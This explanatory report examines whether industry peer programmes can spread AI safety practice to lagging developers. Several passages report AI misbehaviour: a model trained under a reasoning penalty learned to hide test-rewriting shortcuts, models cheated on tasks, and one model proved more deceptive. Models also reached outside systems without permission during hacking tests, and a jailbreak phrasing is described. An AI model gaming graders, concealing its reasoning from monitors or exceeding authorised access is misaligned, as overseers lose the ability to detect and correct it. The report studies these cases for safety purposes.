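# Can peer programmes led by leading developers spread safety practice to lagging AI firms?

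## What is a peer safety programme, and which AI firms lead or lag?

A peer safety programme is an arrangement in which firms in the same industry set, teach or review one another's safety practice. Chemical makers, forestry companies, banks and nuclear power operators have all run them, often after an accident or scandal at one firm had damaged the reputation of the others. The companies that build the most capable AI models have now begun to do the same. In AI, safety practice includes testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It also includes protecting models from theft and deciding who inside the firm can stop a launch. Some developers do a lot of this work and others do very little. Supporters of peer programmes hope that the careful firms will teach the careless ones. The worry is that careless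 firms will join and gain a better reputation without changing their practices.

### Five forms of programme

Programmes differ mostly in how much they ask of members. The least demanding form is a shared code of principles or promises that firms sign, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments brokered at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from twelve companies and list six more that signed without publishing one, among them the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. Even the twelve interpreted the promise differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of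 Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA and Cohere stress domain-specific risks rather than focusing only on catastrophic risk.

In an information exchange, members tell one another about incidents, attacks and test methods. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, works partly this way. Each member decides for itself what to do with the information.

In a coaching cohort, more advanced firms teach a group of less advanced ones over a set period, perhaps with a monthly workshop and an assignment due before the next one. The teaching firms see the problems the others face and notice if one doesn't hand in its work.

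In a peer review, staff from several member firms visit another member, inspect how it operates and write up their findings. American nuclear operators began doing this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and may enforce them, with or without powers from the state. It can punish breaches with sanctions such as public disclosure, fines or expulsion. A well-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which fines and expels American brokerage firms and is overseen by a federal regulator.

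Real programmes mix these forms, and any of them can add third-party verification, in which a non-member checks a member's practice or results. A short code with outside auditors may well constrain a firm more than a club with a long rulebook and no inspectors.

### Strong models, weak safety practice

Here, a "leader" is a firm whose safety practice is well above the industry norm, and a "laggard" is one whose practice is well below it. The terms do not refer to the strength of a firm's models, because a firm can lag in model strength without lagging in safety practice, or the reverse.

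The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes twice a year, shows that a company can build highly capable models and still score poorly on safety. It covers nine companies, chosen mainly because their models rank, or recently ranked, near the top for capability. Their overall safety scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+. Elon Musk's company xAI received an F for safety, and the compilers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

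The opposite case, a firm with modest models but good safety practice, is harder to confirm. G42, an Abu Dhabi firm outside the nine, ranked third of twelve for its safety framework in an assessment that Stelling and colleagues did at the non-profit SaferAI. But they disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework.

The two ratings measure different things. For the index, seven outside experts graded the firms on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of that evidence was public: model documentation, company policies, research papers, press reports, and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of the models. A 35-question survey filled some gaps, but only five of the nine firms answered it, and those five hold the top five places. Careful firms may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised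 their scores, because it gave graders more to reward and is itself one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it, takes official statements as true, and acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor practice from poor disclosure.

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They used only the text of the frameworks, and gave more credit for definite commitments than for wording such as "may consider". A good score therefore means that the developer promises the right things in writing. A developer could set its danger thresholds far too high, or hire weak auditors, without losing points.

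| Developer | Overall grade and score, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | no framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | no framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | no framework |
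| G42 | not rated | 24% |
| Microsoft | not rated | 18% |
| Amazon | not rated | 18% |
| NVIDIA | not rated | 16% |
| Magic | not rated | 11% |
| Naver | not rated | 10% |
| Cohere | not rated | 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first on both lists, and xAI comes last among the five firms that appear on both. Meta's framework scores one point higher than Google DeepMind's because it describes its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind ranks above Meta on the index, which also counts testing, research and openness, where it does better. The framework scores cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

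The highest marks in the industry are only a C+ and 34%, which limits what the best firm can teach. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a firm would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve firms had written for each criterion. The ceiling is 51% and the median score is 18%, so a typical firm could nearly triple its score by copying alone. The ceiling varies by area. In risk governance, which covers who decides and who audits, it is 75%, while the median firm scores 20%. In risk analysis, which includes stating how much risk is too much, it is only 28%, so leaders have little to teach laggards because they have not worked it out themselves.

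Testing models directly avoids relying on documents, so a firm cannot improve its results by writing a better policy. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how models perform on attacks and tasks run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In its reports from November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. However, results can differ between models from the same firm. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of its runs on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The tests also leave out many things that a peer programme might try to change, such as who has the power to halt a release.

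### Four reasons for lagging

A low score leaves open why the firm lags, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A firm may lag because it doesn't know how to do better. Getting a model to show its full abilities in a test takes skill, and a newcomer may run the right test badly and conclude that its model is harmless. Another firm may know how but lack the resources, since a controlled trial of how far a model helps would-be attackers needs experts, participants and time. Another may not want to, because it disputes the risk or would rather put the effort into its next model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, and Cohere sets aside the danger of self-replicating models in its framework on the ground that research on it is immature. A firm may also be outside the group that shares good practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek had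 not signed the Seoul commitments when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, and membership rules, export controls or distrust could also keep a developer out of a closer-knit group.

Coaching mainly addresses a lack of knowledge. It may also lower a firm's costs somewhat if the coach hands over ready-made tests. It does nothing for firms that are not invited, and it offers only persuasion to firms that do not want to change.

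Neither rating measures how much of the present lag comes from a lack of know-how, but the governance scores suggest that some of it has other causes. The frameworks are public, so any developer can read that Anthropic documents something close to an executive risk officer and create the same post. Doing so takes money and will but little instruction, yet none of the other eleven developers documents one. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version dropped, so a lack of know-how is unlikely to explain their absence. Testing is harder to learn from a public policy, and a lagging developer might learn a lot from a few months beside people who do it well.

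### Who joins, and how to tell whether joining helped

Adverse selection occurs when a programme that does not screen its members tends to attract firms with something to hide. A developer facing lawsuits over its chatbot gains more from appearing responsible than a developer with a clean record does. Moral hazard occurs when a member relaxes its efforts after joining because membership protects it from criticism. It might, for instance, drop an outside test that its customers have stopped asking about. Symbolic adoption occurs when a firm accepts a practice on paper without changing what it does. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

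Firms choose whether to join a peer programme, so members and non-members differ before it has any effect. Comparing the two groups afterwards mixes that earlier difference with the programme's effect. In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, an outside auditor scores each firm's safety practice out of 100, five firms join a programme, and the auditor scores all ten again two years later.

| Average score | Before | Two years later | Change |
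|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Five non-members | 40 | 50 | +10 |

Members now score 16 points higher than non-members, and the programme's managers will no doubt put that in the brochure. But members were 20 points ahead before anyone joined. Their rise of 6 points proves nothing either, since the firms outside rose by 10 with no programme at all. (Adverse selection would tilt the comparison the other way. If the worst firms join, a programme that works can look like a failure.)

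Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-members' change from the members' change, which gives 6 − 10 = −4. By this estimate, the programme left members 4 points lower than they would otherwise have been. The method assumes that without the programme, members would have improved as much as non-members did. That is doubtful in this industry, because a firm at 40 has more easy improvements left to make than a firm at 60. If members would have gained only 2 points on their own, the programme raised their scores by 4.

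Fixed effects extend the idea to many firms over many years, including firms that join at different times. The analyst fits an equation of this kind:

score = firm constant + year constant + β × membership + error

Membership is 1 in the years when a firm belongs to the programme and 0 otherwise, and β is the estimated effect of belonging. Each firm has its own constant, which accounts for anything about the firm that stays the same, such as a cautious founder. Each year also has a constant, which accounts for anything that affects all firms equally, such as a new law. For the ten firms above, β is again −4. The constants cannot account for a change inside one firm that coincides with joining. If a new chief executive decides to take safety seriously and signs the firm up in the same month, β will also include the effect of the chief executive's own work on safety.

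Analysts try to get round this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes firms into the programme and affects their safety in no other way. A lottery is the cleanest case. Suppose the organisers had drawn five of the ten firms by lot and invited them, that four accepted, and that one uninvited firm persuaded the organisers to let it join. Two years later the five invited firms average 56.8 and the other five 59.2, so the invitation lowered scores by 2.4 points. It also raised the share of firms that joined from 20% to 80%. Dividing −2.4 by 0.6 gives −4 points as the effect of joining, at least for firms that would join only if invited.

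Organisers rarely assign places by lottery, so researchers use substitutes, such as a firm's distance from the programme's training centre. They then have to argue that distance is not connected with safety in any other way, which the data alone cannot establish. With only ten firms, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points under any of these methods.

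## What do the AI industry's own programmes offer a lagging developer?

A lagging developer might learn something from any of the AI industry's main programmes, though none is meant to teach weaker firms. None chose its members by lottery, and only the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is old enough to have much of a record. In September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and in the same month news came out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body.

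### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-backed non-profit that identifies good practice, supports research, and passes information between companies, governments and outside researchers. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing it to six members. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of papers and news, records no new member since.

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, its founders said that members must develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable of the day), show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint projects. The safety condition guards against adverse selection if members apply it strictly, but it also keeps out the firms with the most to learn. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and the four that belong to the Forum hold the top four places. This is not evidence that the Forum works,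 because the founders chose themselves and other firms had to show a commitment to safety before they could join.

Since March 2025, members have had a voluntary agreement to exchange information that would be risky to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or training data that an attacker has poisoned
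- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who might be behind them
- worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, attack a computer network or act without supervision

The Forum reports that members have shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak collection is easy to use. If a tester at one company finds that a forbidden request gets through when it is phrased as an exam question in a rarely used language, the company can add the prompt to the collection for another member to try on its own model. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so the second company may find the weakness before an outsider does. To fix it, the company has to retrain the model or add a filter, which requires skills that a list of prompts can't teach.

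Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, questions that either a student or a weapon-maker might ask. The guidance covers how a model should respond and comes with data for testing whether the model does so.

All this is the Forum's own account. The Forum says the exchange has supported members' safety work, but doesn't say how many items were shared or name any company that changed a model as a result. The agreement allows but does not require members to share. An outsider can't tell whether Meta, the member with the lowest grade, has learned much from the others.

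Non-members can read the Forum's public papers. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as the components of a safety framework, security for AI agents, and testing in several languages for weapons risks. One report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, covers how companies test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The Forum calls it a snapshot of current practice because the science is changing so fast. These papers would save a newcomer a good deal of time, but non-members do not get the jailbreak collections, the test data or the warnings about attackers.

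The Forum plans to change this a little. Its February 2026 priorities included a pilot exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also planned to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its list of papers and news contains nothing on how the pilot went.

None of this is a coaching cohort, and the Forum doesn't mention one in its stated aims or its list of papers and announcements. The pilot comes closest, but it would mainly give outside firms more material to read.

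Firms outside the Forum have other options. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a risk-management framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A lagging developer that sends an engineer to the meetings may learn a lot, provided the leading developers send engineers too. Another option is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members when it proposed its own guidelines in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A body of that size can circulate guidelines widely, but it would struggle to give each member as much attention as a small cohort would.

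### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after the administration's new official term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Unlike the Forum, the accord includes xAI.

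Most of the text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The company also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
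3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the faults get fixed.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on a dummy network that someone has mistakenly left connected to the internet. Under the first layer, an alarm should go off when the model contacts a real system. The internal team should already have checked that the alarm works. The outside auditor later tests such alarms independently, and the directors hear about any that failed.

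The second, third and fourth layers cover who checks whom, where Stelling and colleagues found the most room for copying. The first layer takes more skill because it depends on testing models well. The accord's only provision for learning is a promise to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. Those meetings would at least bring xAI together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but nothing in the reported text requires the better firms to help the others.

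The accord calls for an auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass. For example, it could test each model with just ten easy questions about chemical weapons and pass because it reliably asks all ten. The accord's text, as reported, also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. The nearest thing to a sanction is the accord's acknowledgement that it may one day make sense to turn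 these steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as formal industry self-regulation.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still calls nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also names it among the companies at the meeting. A government body is therefore following progress, which is more oversight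 than the Forum's members face. But the companies will have to choose their auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check.

It is also unclear who checks the quality of auditors, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work would probably bring it business. The question is still fair, because a lagging developer that wants the credit without the effort will look for an undemanding auditor, and the accord does not stop it from hiring one.

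### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a self-regulatory organisation that might fill this gap, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

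At first, the three labs also wanted government involvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their chiefs' views in July and found that all three favoured a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to systems that are too dangerous. They disagreed over whether the government alone should have the final say.

The present plan has no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which broke the story in September. The fullest account of that reporting is in Chinese, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves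 first. They had already begun talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

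Which developers the Authority will cover is also unsettled, and this matters a great deal to a lagging developer. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to face assessment at first. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. A capability threshold makes sense if the aim is to catch the most dangerous systems, but it would exclude a developer with middling models and very poor safety practice until its models improved. The developer would then come under the standards with bad habits already in place.

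Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan also lacks the enforcement powers. The labs hoped to launch the Authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was still no public sign of an opening, and the accord's deadline for hiring auditors will probably pass before the Authority can certify any.

| Developer | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | In the Frontier Model Forum | Signed the White House accord | Planning the Standards Authority |
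|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | C | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | C | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | D+ | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | not rated | yes | no | no |
| Amazon | not rated | yes | no | no |
| NVIDIA | not rated | no | yes | no |
| xAI | F | no | yes | no |
| Z.ai | D- | no | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek | F | no | no | no |
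| Mistral | F | no | no | no |

Four of the five companies with the lowest grades belong to none of the three programmes. Three of those four are Chinese and one is French. The accord was never likely to include them, because it is between American companies and the US president.

### What the leaders could teach

Leading developers could teach what their staff have learned from experience, as well as how to run a test. An experienced security engineer, for example, knows which connections people forget to cut when they isolate a test network. Some of the most useful knowledge is about mistakes, because a firm that hears about a mistake in time can easily avoid it.

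Google described one such mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Explaining it requires some background. In much of a model's training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models trained this way sometimes learn shortcuts, such as rewriting a test so that a broken program passes when the task was to repair the program. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps the developer because a model that is about to rewrite the test will often write that down.

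Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by still taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer that had only the first figure would have thought the penalty had worked. It would have kept the penalty, perhaps increased it, and continued to trust the written reasoning as it became less reliable. Google could see the problem because it could find shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them.

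The simplest lesson, which any firm can now read for free, is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Knowing this rule is evidently not enough, because Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise reasoning, yet the penalty still reached the reasoning by accident. A lagging firm would also need to check, before each run, exactly which text the grader reads, and to count shortcuts independently, for instance by comparing the test files before and after the model has worked on them.

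Here a coach could add to the published account. An engineer from Google could go through another firm's graders with its training team, perhaps find the same fault, and explain how Google noticed it. The published account covers only one run at one company, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other models, but the check takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. Google also gives up very little by sharing it, since it doesn't help a rival build a stronger model.

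### Competition law and secrecy

Other lessons would demand more of the leaders, and some might get them into legal trouble. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever good they may do. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even where this would clearly be beneficial.

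Legal uncertainty may itself discourage some collaboration. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official guidance. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that the two agencies reinstate and update such guidance, and state that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies could do this without Congress. A later Lawfare article considered the hardest case, in which several developers agree to pause their work together. A pause might be very valuable for safety, but it is also an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

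Coaching carries little antitrust risk, because a workshop on how to run a biological-risk test doesn't involve setting prices or delaying products. The risk grows when firms move from explaining how to test to agreeing on what must happen afterwards, such as a common threshold above which nobody releases a model, or a rule that shuts out firms without a certificate. Competition law is therefore more of a problem for the planned Standards Authority than for a coaching cohort. The Forum has run its exchange since 2025 with legal safeguards meant to keep it within antitrust law, so some sharing is possible. Lawyers would still want firms to avoid discussing sales plans and release dates.

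Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle. A developer may have to reveal what an unreleased model can do in order to explain how it tests the model, and may have to reveal how it trained the model in order to explain a safeguard. The firm receiving help has the same worry, because a coach who inspects its graders will see how it trains its own models. xAI, for example, might not want Google's engineers to see this. The Forum has also published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. A leader that suspects a rival of doing this is very unlikely to give it extra access to a model, even for safety tests.

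Some safety-testing material is dangerous to share. Testers need hard questions and correct answers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a good set of answers might itself help someone make one. The Forum keeps some of its resources private for this reason. Sharing with lagging firms is riskier, because a firm with weak safety practice may also have weak security and might leak the material. A leader could instead run the test on the other firm's model and share only the score, but the other firm would not learn how to run the test.

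### The leaders' own failures

The leaders are also still working much of this out. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

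A lagging firm could learn from this how to give a test result enough weight to stop a launch, but not how to avoid building such a model, which OpenAI had not managed itself. The company's record on heeding warnings is also mixed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its requirements are now stricter and are slowing its releases.

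Anthropic has the highest grade in the industry, but it had similar trouble. By September 2026 it had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. It also faulted the models, which in its judgement had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

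Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environment. All three companies belong to the Forum, and they had agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities more than a year before the disclosures began. The incidents show that in the summer of 2026 the leaders could not have taught anyone a reliable way to isolate a hacking test, though by the autumn they could teach a good deal about how such tests go wrong. The incidents do not show that the exchange failed, because some may have happened before any member knew enough to warn the others, and outsiders cannot see how many more the exchange prevented.

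### Objections and replies from the companies

Some of the firms that might receive help do not want it on these terms. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), his complaint is about who writes the rules, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere had the lowest score of the twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed, so it could gain a lot from better practice, but it could also lose a lot if it had to meet a rival's standard to do business.

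Smaller labs made a related complaint in August 2026, objecting that the US government was keeping its rulebook for frontier AI private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). This secrecy makes the standard hard to copy for firms without access to it.

Hassabis expects companies to provide most of the money for a standards body, because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. Gomez's question about who gets to write the rules remains unanswered. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought a new organisation would not necessarily solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to respond to public worry.

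Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the White House accord a start, though Amodei had been pressing for a slowdown and Zuckerberg had opposed new regulation only weeks before he signed. Huang, who had also objected to new rules, signed too. All three may have accepted the accord because it let each company choose its own controls and hire its own auditor.

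## Why would a leader coach a rival, and when would the rival change?

An AI developer that coaches a rival gives up some of its best testers' time to help a firm that competes for its customers. The usual explanation is that an accident at the rival would hurt the developer too.

### A shared reputation

Outsiders often judge a firm partly by what other firms in its industry do. Business strategy researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002, by analogy with a common pasture that any herder can overgraze at the others' expense. A firm that skimps on safety keeps all the savings but shares the reputational damage with the rest of its industry.

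*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites stock market studies in which one firm's trouble cost others money. After a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall. The losses may reflect blame, or investors may suspect that competitors' products have the same fault, and Barnett and King acknowledge that the studies do not separate these causes. In either case, the competitors had a reason to want the problem behind the recall prevented.

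Outsiders sometimes punish a whole industry because they cannot tell its members apart. The US government could not establish which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Regulators may also write a single rule for everyone because it is easier to administer. If one developer's model helped someone release a dangerous virus, legislators might well restrict every developer, and a careful developer could not prevent this by being more careful.

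*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the European chlorine industry, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that it depends on the worst contributor, just as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. If AI's reputation works this way, a leader gains much more from a laggard's first safety test than from a tenth test of its own.

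This motive is weaker when outsiders can tell firms apart. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that well-informed campaigners and customers can reward careful firms and penalise careless ones. A leader then benefits from the contrast with a careless rival, and coaching the rival would reduce that contrast. Public ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's index may therefore give laggards more reason to improve and leaders less reason to help them. Leaders still have some reason to help, because a law provoked by the worst firm will probably bind them too.

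### Who pays for the coaching

A better industry reputation benefits every firm, including those that did nothing to earn it, so each firm would like another to pay for it. In *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry on his theory, the economist Mancur Olson argues that the group member with the most to gain may pay for a shared benefit alone, and the others then have no reason to contribute.

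Suppose a round of coaching costs $10 million and spares the industry $60 million in expected losses, shared among firms in proportion to their size. A firm that makes up a quarter of the industry saves $15 million, so it is willing to pay the whole bill. A firm that makes up a tenth saves only $6 million, so it won't pay the bill alone, but it still benefits if the larger firm pays. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

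Suppose a second round would cost $10 million and save the industry another $30 million. The largest firm's share of those savings is only $7.5 million, so it stops after the first round. Two large firms could split the cost, and Olson thinks such bargains are realistic in small groups, where each firm can see what difference its contribution makes. Frontier AI is a small enough industry for this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning a standards body among themselves.

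A firm's stake in its industry's reputation depends on more than its size. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) expected chemical firms to care more about that reputation if the public knew them well and if chemicals made up most of their business. General Electric made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company. By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose for their size than Amazon, which could survive if the AI industry were disgraced. King and Lenox add that a company like DuPont might even give poor performers its proprietary technology if it gained more from improving the industry than from keeping the technology secret.

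Olson's other solution is a "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member contributes. Doctors' associations, for example, offer members journals, referrals and insurance. The Frontier Model Forum's private collections of jailbreaks could work the same way if the Forum gave them only to members that shared their own. Its current agreement does not require anyone to share.

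### Forestalling laws and raising rivals' costs

A leader may also want to avoid government regulation. Lenox argues that legislators may not pass a costlier law if they believe an industry is policing itself. A leader with this motive needs laggards to look safe for as long as legislators are paying attention, and laggards can do that for less than it would cost them to be safe.

In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) find this explanation plausible for some programmes, such as the climate schemes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of binding rules. But they note that campaign groups critical of business have founded programmes too, and that a programme founded to head off a law may later become serious. The motive of heading off a law only partly fits the AI leaders, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally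 wanted the government involved in their standards body.

Another possible motive is to raise rivals' costs. A developer that already runs 50 tests before each release has no new expense if those tests become compulsory, while a smaller competitor has to hire a testing team. Lenox reports that some antitrust experts suspect leading firms of using self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, mention a similar criticism, that complicated government rules may protect established firms from newcomers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere expressed much the same suspicion when he accused the large American labs of forming a cartel.

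Coaching doesn't fit this motive well, because it lowers the rival's costs. A leader that lobbies for a demanding certificate deserves more suspicion if it offers rivals no help in meeting it.

### Change without penalties

Even with a willing coach, the lagging firm has to do the work, and a programme run by competitors has few ways to force it to. In some New England lobster communities, fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Lenox notes that companies can't use similar punishments, because the law forbids them to destroy a rival's property or organise a boycott against it. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave the programme.

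King and Lenox describe three ways a programme without penalties might still change its members. They studied Responsible Care, the environmental and safety programme that American chemical makers began in 1989.

Informal pressure relies on embarrassment, as when a company's poor results come up at a closed meeting of chief executives and its own chief executive is in the room. The chemical makers' association considered this its most effective tool, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A firm in a coaching cohort would face similar pressure if it were the only one at the monthly workshop that hadn't done the assignment.

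A programme may also change norms, meaning what managers regard as part of their job. The codes of Responsible Care extended a chemical maker's responsibility beyond its plants to the whole life of its products. Managers at an AI developer might likewise come to feel responsible for what people do with its model after release. A firm whose managers accept that responsibility will keep up the practice when nobody is watching, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they really accept it.

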